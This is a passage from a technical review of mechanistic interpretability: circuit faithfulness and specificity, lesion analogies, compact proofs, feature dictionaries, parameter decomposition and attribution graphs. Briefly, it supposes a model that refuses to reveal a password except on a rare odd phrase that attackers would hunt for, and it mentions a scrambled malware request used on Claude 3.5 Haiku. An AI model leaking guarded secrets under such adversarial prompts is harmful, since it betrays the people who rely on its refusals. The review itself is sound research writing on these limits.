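Mahale also tested whether these were different circuits with the same function, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. But two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

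For the smallest circuits, this result provides little evidence about mechanisms. They predicted the right name only about half the time, so they weren't doing the task at all, and there is no reason to expect their answers to agree. The larger circuits reached 95% accuracy with kappa still below 0.05, so their few errors were on different sentences. They may work differently, or they may work in the same way but have been disrupted on different sentences because the ablations varied from one circuit to another.

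The same correction for chance weakens one piece of evidence for a single copying mechanism. In the copying study, pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. These circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the shared core and the heads in it, and Mahale didn't test for such a core in name completion.

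## Whether the subnetwork belongs to the task

The fifth premise is that the part belongs to the task, rather than to one dataset or to every task. Removing units and testing only one task can't establish this. For example, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small is necessary for completing names, but nothing suggests that it is specific to names.

### A transistor that only one game needs

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The chip's "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

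One of their experiments imitated studies of brain damage. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The reported counts add up to one more than the chip's total.)

About 80% of the transistors that at least one game needed were needed by all three. Donkey Kong depends on these transistors, but studying them would teach us nothing specific to that game. Another 186 were each needed by only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits.

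Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers. If only Donkey Kong does such a sum before its first frame, disabling the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. But the transistor would do the same job in any program, and a fourth game might need it too. It looks specific to Donkey Kong only because the researchers tested so few games, and only the first moments of each. Forcing a transistor on can also send false signals to the rest of the chip, so some of the damage may come from the replacement value, as it can when an analyst sets a neuron to zero.

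Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for instance by making the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. They consider this extremely difficult or impossible with a brain. Researchers who study language models have more control because they can write any prompt, but choosing the prompt doesn't let them choose which computations the model performs.

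### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have a stricter test for separate functions, called *double dissociation*. Damage in one place must harm the first task but not the second, and damage elsewhere must do the reverse. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), gives an example from reading. One patient could read every regular word and made-up word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some researchers concluded that the brain has one route for whole words and another for spelling rules.

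A single patient would be weaker evidence. If two tasks use the same system and one relies on it more heavily, mild damage may harm only that one. The opposite pattern shouldn't occur, because damage severe enough to harm the task that relies on the system less would harm the other even more. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) sets out this reasoning but argues that such clear-cut cases may be the exception. The inference can also go wrong in the microprocessor. If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the games doubly dissociate, although the chip has no separate machinery for either.

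Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in small networks that they had not divided into modules. A typical network had 8 on/off inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. The rule was to copy the input to the output. When the first four inputs were all on or all off, a "sub-rule" required the network to flip the last three as well. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the rule and 32 the sub-rule. The table shows some of the strongest effects of damage.

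| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the sub-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing hidden unit 1 | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing hidden unit 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two input connections produce a clear double dissociation, but Bullinaria and Chater don't interpret them as parts of a rule module and a sub-rule module. The network had twice as many hidden units as it needed, yet a few units and connections still had a large influence on the output. Removing one of these can harm performance on one kind of input more than the other, even if the removed unit or connection has no identifiable function by itself.

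They also found that some tasks produce dissociations more readily than others. In 10,000 trials with random weights, 806 showed a statistically significant difference between rule and sub-rule, when only 100 would be expected if the test's assumptions held. The test probably treats errors on similar inputs as independent when they tend to occur together. A different task, based on parity, produced fewer dissociations than expected. A researcher who finds a dissociation in a trained network therefore needs to know how often the same tasks dissociate in one with random weights.

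According to Bullinaria, he and Chater concluded in 1995 that when a larger network spreads the computation over enough units, only single dissociations remain, with rules surviving damage better than exceptions. Inputs that follow a rule reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them sooner and answers them by a wider margin. Damage shrinks all the margins, so the answers with the narrowest margins fail first. A network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to keep any single unit from dominating.

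Bullinaria later found an exception to this conclusion. Frequent training examples also end up with wide margins, so he offset the irregular examples' disadvantage by showing them to the network about 30 times as often as regular ones. Light damage then caused errors mostly on regular examples and heavy damage mostly on irregular ones, although the network had no separate module for either type. This result required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but a similar balance may exist in real languages, where irregular words tend to survive only if they are common.

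He also discusses a reading network built by Plaut, in which one set of connections mattered more for abstract words and another for concrete words. The network used both sets for both kinds of word, and Bullinaria thinks that whether to call the sets modules is a question of terminology. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, report apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. Chater eventually concluded that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case has to be judged on its merits. Even so, double dissociation is a more demanding test than measuring the damage to one task, which is all that many circuit studies do.

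### Units that recur and units that are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits across tasks in language models. They tested *consistency*, which is how far the same units recur across different inputs of one task, and *specificity*, which is how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for others.

Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. In each model they analysed both components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and single MLP neurons. Each model had 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

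They scored every unit separately on each of 1,000 prompts per task, using integrated gradients, and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They measured consistency as

reuse = average over prompts of (units in both the prompt's circuit and the task's circuit) ÷ (units in the prompt's circuit)

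To measure specificity, they set a circuit's units to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts:

specificity gap = (loss on a task from removing its own circuit) − (average loss on it from removing another task's circuit)

They repeated everything with a second method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer. The reuse figures below are medians.

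| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a different task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own. The neuron circuits were specific, but most of the neurons in one prompt's circuit appeared in fewer than half of the other prompts' circuits. Name completion was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because it is mostly attention heads that move names between tokens.

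High reuse does not show that the components matter. On the logic task, the same components kept recurring, but removing them hurt performance little more than removing random components of the same types. Li and Subramani also tracked a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, during training. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, although the model performed at about chance for most of its training. The same components can therefore recur before a model can do the task.

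### Why component circuits look alike

Part of the overlap between component circuits follows from the selection method. Integrated gradients strongly favoured MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, so a circuit of about 20 components would contain around 19 of them, and any two sets of 19 must share at least 12. Keeping 10% of this model therefore keeps most of the blocks that process each token.

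The same preference helps to explain why, measured by overlap, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. With integrated gradients, the component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A reader comparing published circuits from different methods could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

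Removing that many blocks could also hide real specificity. If a model produces nonsense without either of two circuits, both removals do the maximum damage, so the gap between them is zero regardless of what the circuits do. Relevance patching has the opposite problem. Removing the component circuits it found did only slightly more harm than removing matched random sets, so there was little damage to compare.

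In a further experiment that partly avoids these difficulties, Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in the circuit of every prompt, then separated those shared by two tasks from those exclusive to one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the exclusive ones generally hurt other tasks at least about as much as their own. But removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some components seem to belong to a task. The main results also held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, and the gap for integrated gradients rose only to 1.6 points.

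In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. These components appear to be general-purpose and may be worth studying for their own sake. A model that reuses a few operations across many tasks may generalise better than one that learns each task separately.

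Merullo and colleagues found that name completion and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that a high overlap could also mean that every task needs those heads. Comparing the overlap with that of unrelated tasks can help separate the two explanations.

The low reuse of neurons also needs careful interpretation, because most neurons in a prompt's circuit may contribute very little, and their ranking could easily change from prompt to prompt. Each circuit contained at least 22,000 neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues had found that about 200 were nearly enough to match verbs to subjects. But reuse stayed much lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried, down to 1% of the neurons. The neurons that did recur, typically fewer than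 1% of the total, were enough to produce the large specificity gaps. These results would fit a small, specific core surrounded by neurons that vary with the input.

In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which the researchers tested learned features, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so they did not combine the two advantages. None of the tasks required a long answer or several steps, and larger models might behave differently.

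### One circuit for two tasks

Neurons might also vary from prompt to prompt because the model doesn't process all prompts in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a standard search would reveal this. The researchers mixed two tasks, simple addition and *entity binding*, and looked for a single circuit. In entity binding, the model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and then has to name what box D contains. The researchers kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured faithfulness on each task.

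| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task failed on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for them. Yet the circuit found on the mixture of both tasks was at least as faithful as the separate ones. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit is therefore mostly the two separate circuits merged, which can't be detected from its high faithfulness.

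These results came from running circuits alone, whereas Li and Subramani, who found that circuits for different tasks were nearly interchangeable, removed them. This difference may explain why the findings seem to conflict. Suppose task 1 needs units A and B, and task 2 needs A and C. Removing A and B ruins both tasks, so the circuit for task 1 looks unspecific. Keeping only A and B leaves task 1 working but breaks task 2, so the same circuit looks specific. A claim that a circuit is specific to a task therefore has to include how it was tested.

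### Circuits that fail on a reworded task

The same merging could happen within a single task. To look for it, the researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks: name completion, entity binding, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants differed in complexity (two names or three), syntax (active or passive) or subject matter (names or single letters). The researchers found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on the other variants of the same kind. A circuit *transfers* to another variant if it is about as faithful there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise in the test.

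| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, a drop that a researcher testing only the first object would not have seen.

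However, most of the failures are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because when transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. For example, the circuit for adding three numbers in Llama also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, but they are only 5% of the total. Entity binding also accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall figures mostly describe that task. Changing the prompts doesn't always change the circuit's function. All the sequence pairs transferred, and in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits that differed only with word frequency shared a core.

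Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all. Researchers have to run a circuit on another variant to find out whether it works there.

### Letting the model sort the examples

The remedy proposed in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* is to group the prompts by how the model processes them, and only then look for circuits. The steps are:

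1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, record the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of connections to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The ordinary workflow averages the scores over all prompts first, so a mechanism that only a few prompts use can disappear into the average.

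Grouping worked well on mixtures of tasks. The researchers combined name-completion and repeated-sequence prompts for GPT-2 small, and the method sorted them into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The sequence circuits were faithful on sequence prompts but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all the name prompts, and the name circuits showed the reverse. When the researchers divided the same prompts at random, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

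The results within a task were less clear. In the 7 pairs that transferred in neither direction, grouping kept the two variants largely apart, and in 4 of them different circuits clearly covered different variants. But random groups also gave a visible division in 2 of the 7. For the pairs that transferred in one or both directions, grouping was not consistently better than a random division. The researchers also had to supply the number of variants, because choosing it automatically produced too many groups.

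Two prompts can have different scores just because their words are in different positions, so prompts in separate groups don't necessarily rely on separate mechanisms. The researchers therefore treat the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by checking whether each circuit works on its own group and fails on the others.

### What a task definition has to include

"Completing names" is too vague to define a task, even with a score and contrasting inputs, because it leaves open how many names there are and whether their order varies. A defensible definition also specifies the range of inputs. The researcher then has to test the circuit on variants across that range, including some that weren't used to find it. If a circuit transfers from two names to three but not to the passive voice, it is a circuit for completing names in active sentences.

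Judging whether a subnetwork belongs to a task requires scores for individual prompts as well as the average. A circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.8 might score 0.8 on every prompt, or 1 on four-fifths of them and 0 on the rest. In the second case, the task definition probably covers two different computations.

The definition also needs a control task. Li and Subramani showed that even unrelated tasks can have a lot in common, so comparing the task with unrelated ones can rule out units that every task needs. A control more similar to the task is more informative. For name completion, it might use the same sentences but ask which name occurs twice. Units that matter equally for both questions may be involved in reading names, but they don't explain how the model picks the name that occurs once. Using such a control is close to Jonas and Kording's idea of isolating one operation, though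 the two questions might still differ in more than one step.

Grouping prompts by how the model processes them can lead to circular reasoning. If a researcher drops every prompt on which the circuit fails, the circuit will be faithful on the rest by construction. To avoid this, the researcher has to describe the group without referring to the circuit, for example as "questions about the first object in a list", and then use that description to choose new prompts. If the circuit is faithful on those prompts and fails on prompts outside the description, the grouping holds beyond the prompts used to form it. Some groups may have no such description, and assigning new prompts to them is still an open problem.

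## What studying the whole network adds, and what it costs

The sixth premise is that researchers can answer their question while ignoring what their analysis leaves out. This premise can fail even when a circuit is faithful, unique and specific to its task.

Suppose a model should refuse to reveal a password, and the margin is the logit for refusing minus the logit for revealing it. On 9,999 of 10,000 test prompts, the margin is 10. On the remaining prompt, an odd phrase activates a few extra units and the margin is −10, so the model reveals the password. The average margin is 9.998. A circuit without the extra units has a margin of 9.5 on every prompt. If the fully ablated network has a margin of 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 9.5/9.998, or about 95%.

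With the extra units, the circuit would reproduce the failure, with a margin of −9.5 on the odd prompt. But its faithfulness would fall slightly, from 95.02% to 95.00%, so a search that maximises faithfulness would leave those units out. Including them would slightly improve a score that compares the circuit with the model prompt by prompt, because the average difference in margin would shrink from 0.502 to 0.500.

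This circuit explains how the model usually refuses to reveal passwords, but it can't establish that no part of the model reveals them, because it leaves some units out. It also can't predict the response to unfamiliar prompts, which may activate units that the test prompts didn't. Both problems matter for worst-case claims, because someone who wants the password will search for an unusual phrase that makes the model reveal it. Testing the full model on more prompts is only a partial solution. If one prompt in a million contains such a phrase, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

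### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Proofs can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower limits on their accuracy across every input they can receive. Hadad and colleagues' proofs, by contrast, compare a circuit with the network only near particular images.

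Gross and colleagues trained 151 models to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP blocks, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

The longest proof runs the model on all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs and needs no explanation of how the model works. A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover the input 5, 9, 30, 12, it checks inputs ending in 12 that are made from 30, 12 and 5, and those made from 30, 12 and 9. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original input right.

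Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and have to allow for whatever it leaves out. An ordinary ablation replaces an unexplained part's output with a typical value, but a proof has to assume the value that does the most harm. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer ahead by 5, and two unexplained parts can each change the lead by up to 3. Although these changes may nearly always cancel out, the proof must allow for a loss of 6, so it can't certify that the network gets that input right.

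| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but treat linked quantities as independent | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the provable part of that accuracy changes. The last proof does worse because it sets separate limits on quantities that depend on the same number, which allows combinations that can't occur.

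Even a part that hardly affects the models' answers can make a proof's guarantee almost useless. The direct route from the last number to the output, which bypasses the attention head, contributes almost nothing to the answers. Yet one proof guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3% with a careful limit on the unexplained part of this route, and only 0.0003% with a cruder limit.

The problem grows when several approximations follow one another. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of their product has a small error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

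For proofs of the same length, better explanations tended to give better guarantees. The proved accuracy was closer to the real accuracy in models whose attention scores depended more purely on the size of each number. Researchers can therefore use the method to evaluate explanations as well as models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method this way and lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) alongside the original.

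However, a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong. To rule out a failure, the proof would have to certify every input. The models also lacked MLP blocks and normalisation, which ordinary language models have. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), proving nontrivial properties of large, general AI systems is well beyond what mechanistic interpretability can currently support.

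### Dictionaries of learned features

Other researchers try to describe the whole network in readable units before choosing any task. The most common approach is to train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity over a large amount of text. This gives a dictionary of features, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates each one.

With such a dictionary, a researcher could look for features related to passwords without first finding a prompt that makes the model reveal one. But the dictionary doesn't capture everything, so a feature missing from it may still be present in the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result in which researchers replaced the activity of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a version trained with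 10% of the computing power.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can then follow the connections from one feature to the next. But a transcoder is a separately trained network, so it may reach the same output by a different method from the block's.

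### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition avoids this particular problem by dividing up the network's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component takes the dot product of the input with a vector, v, multiplies a second vector, u, by the result, and adds the product to the output. If v is (1, −1), u is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 1), the dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, so the component adds 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) to the output.

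A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so researchers need criteria for a good split. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the components to add up to the original weights, and each input to use as few of them as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues add a stricter test for concluding that an input doesn't use a component.

In their method, a second network estimates each component's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 must stay intact. Any combination of components with an importance of 0 can be removed, fully or partly, and the output should stay the same. During training, the method tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.

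Testing combinations of components exposes pairs that cancel out, like the +1 and −1 units in Niels and Iván's example, so both count as important. It also rules out decompositions that invent a component for every training text, each designed to give the right output for that text. Such a decomposition could reproduce the model perfectly by keeping the right component each time, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

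If the test succeeds, researchers can also combine their explanations. The components that matter for either of two inputs should together give the right output on both. Researchers could in principle repeat this to build an account of the whole network from small parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of a four-layer language model. These hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters. They left out the matrix that converts tokens to and from vectors, which holds nearly all the rest. About 10,000 components were in use, with an average of 205 at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different components kept. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model would have needed to predict equally well.

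| Components kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The model reached an error of 2.94, only 0.23 above 2.71, after less than an eighth of its training. The components left out at each token therefore account for much of what the model learned later.

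Removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant components can wreck the network's output. A search for damaging combinations reached a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add a little noise to a logit, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so they cancel. Removing only the negative ones shifts the logit by 5. The same difficulty arose in the compact proofs under the assumption that small errors combine in the worst way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. That is reasonable for those purposes, and the intact model never undergoes the adversarial removals, but a decomposition that meets only this requirement can't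 support worst-case claims.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter as many as the model was trained on, and each step required several runs of the model. The network that estimates importance used vectors of 2,048 numbers, compared with 768 in the model it analysed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing the model on only one kind of text could take much less computation, but it would miss components that matter only on other text.

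Newer methods work on larger models but haven't yet provided a comparable account of a whole one. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) learn features and weight components together and train the components to reproduce the output of a single matrix. They compared methods on one matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To test whether the components were interpretable, they showed a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick out the fifth. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62% of the time with their components and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. They also found components that match the steps of the name-completion circuit, without using that circuit in training.

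*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports results for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its method can produce a replacement for a full model after further training, but as with skeletonization, that training makes the replacement partly a new network.

### Tracing one prompt through a replacement

Attribution graphs combine the two strategies. Researchers first replace much of the network with a more readable one, then study only the part that affects the response to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic using an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

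1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, and record the difference between each MLP block's real output and the imitation. Add these differences back as *error nodes*, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from this run.
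3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is the feature's activation times the weight of the connection, so a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the model's answer.
5. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

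When the researchers gave the 18-layer model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG". In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connected to features for producing its first letter, and those features connected to the answer.

Without the corrections in step 2, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts, using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Adding the corrections makes the outputs match exactly by construction. This match is no evidence that the features explain the answer, because the error nodes could supply any amount of it.

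Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the features explain. Their *completeness score* is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. This score is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. In one representative graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

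Replacement is lower because errors can enter at any step. If every node gets 80% of its input from features, only 51% of the influence avoids errors over three steps. Cross-layer features raise replacement by shortening the paths. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37.

More recent scores vary. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and an average completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts, slightly better than the 0.577 and 0.894 of a per-layer version. Since the models and prompts differ, these figures don't show how much the field has improved.

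A high replacement score also doesn't mean a graph is readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph containing all the model's original neurons has a score of 1, because it has no errors. The paper therefore compares features and neurons at the same number of active units. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. In the newer comparison, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active, but another did not. The test used only 30 prompts, but it weakens the case for training a dictionary.

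### What the graphs leave out

Step 4 leaves out even more of the computation. The graph for another acronym had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting it to 55 nodes, at the default setting, lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. The researcher has to ignore both the error nodes and the features too minor to display.

The errors are also worst where a safety researcher might most need an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on, and the same may be true of many inputs that researchers didn't anticipate.

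The graph also can't explain the attention patterns, because it holds them fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, a graph for the name-completion task wouldn't show how the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "John". Anthropic later introduced a way to break down attention as well, in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their weight components can identify functions spread over several heads, while this extension doesn't.

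The graphs normally include only active features, although an inactive feature can be essential to explaining an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that those features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

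A graph for one prompt may also be of little help in understanding the next. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. The researchers often group features with similar meanings by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but takes time and probably loses information.

The replacement may also work differently from the original. When the researchers removed features from the original model on 20 prompts, the size of the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. In a broader test, they disturbed the replacement and the original in the same way, and the responses were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

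The method has some independent support. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found interesting structure in how GPT-2 compares numbers, but it also hints that such replacements may divide up a computation differently. A preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) claims that a feature's connections to later features predict whether changing that feature will steer the model.

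Training the transcoder takes most of the computing time, but researchers can then use it on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* reports training a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Reading the graphs still takes considerable human effort for each prompt.

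### The dispute over chosen tasks

Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Toward Transparent AI*, has criticised mechanistic interpretability for favouring small tasks that researchers choose themselves. If they choose tasks because the answer looks simple, their successes are weak evidence of how the same methods would do on behaviour that matters for safety.

Whole-network methods only partly answer this criticism, because researchers still choose which results to show. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated model editing by changing one of their components so that the model completed emoticons with "o". They call the example cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few components used only for emoticons. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. Ameisen and colleagues focused on cases in which attention wasn't the crucial step, and report many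 others in which their graphs were essentially useless.

An essay published by AI Frontiers questions whether mechanistic explanation is the right approach to systems this complex. A large network may have no accurate description short enough for a person to understand, in which case better dictionaries won't solve the problem. The results so far give this view some support. Keeping about 205 components per token lost much of what even a small model had learned, and Gross and colleagues suspect that some of the regularities their proofs need have no short description.

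The usual reply is that an explanation can be useful without being complete, as one participant in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* also argued. For example, Wang and colleagues used the name-completion circuit to predict that repeating the second name would cause errors, and it did. The suppressed "can't answer" features suggest why a model sometimes makes up facts about a name it recognises. Neither account covers the whole network, but researchers could test both on the intact model.

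This reply works for explanations and for edits that researchers can check. It doesn't help with a claim that a model has no hidden way to reveal a password, and it doesn't establish how often a partial explanation will be useful. To find out how often, researchers could draw prompts at random from the behaviour they care about, apply the method to all of them, and report how often it led to a correct prediction about the full model.
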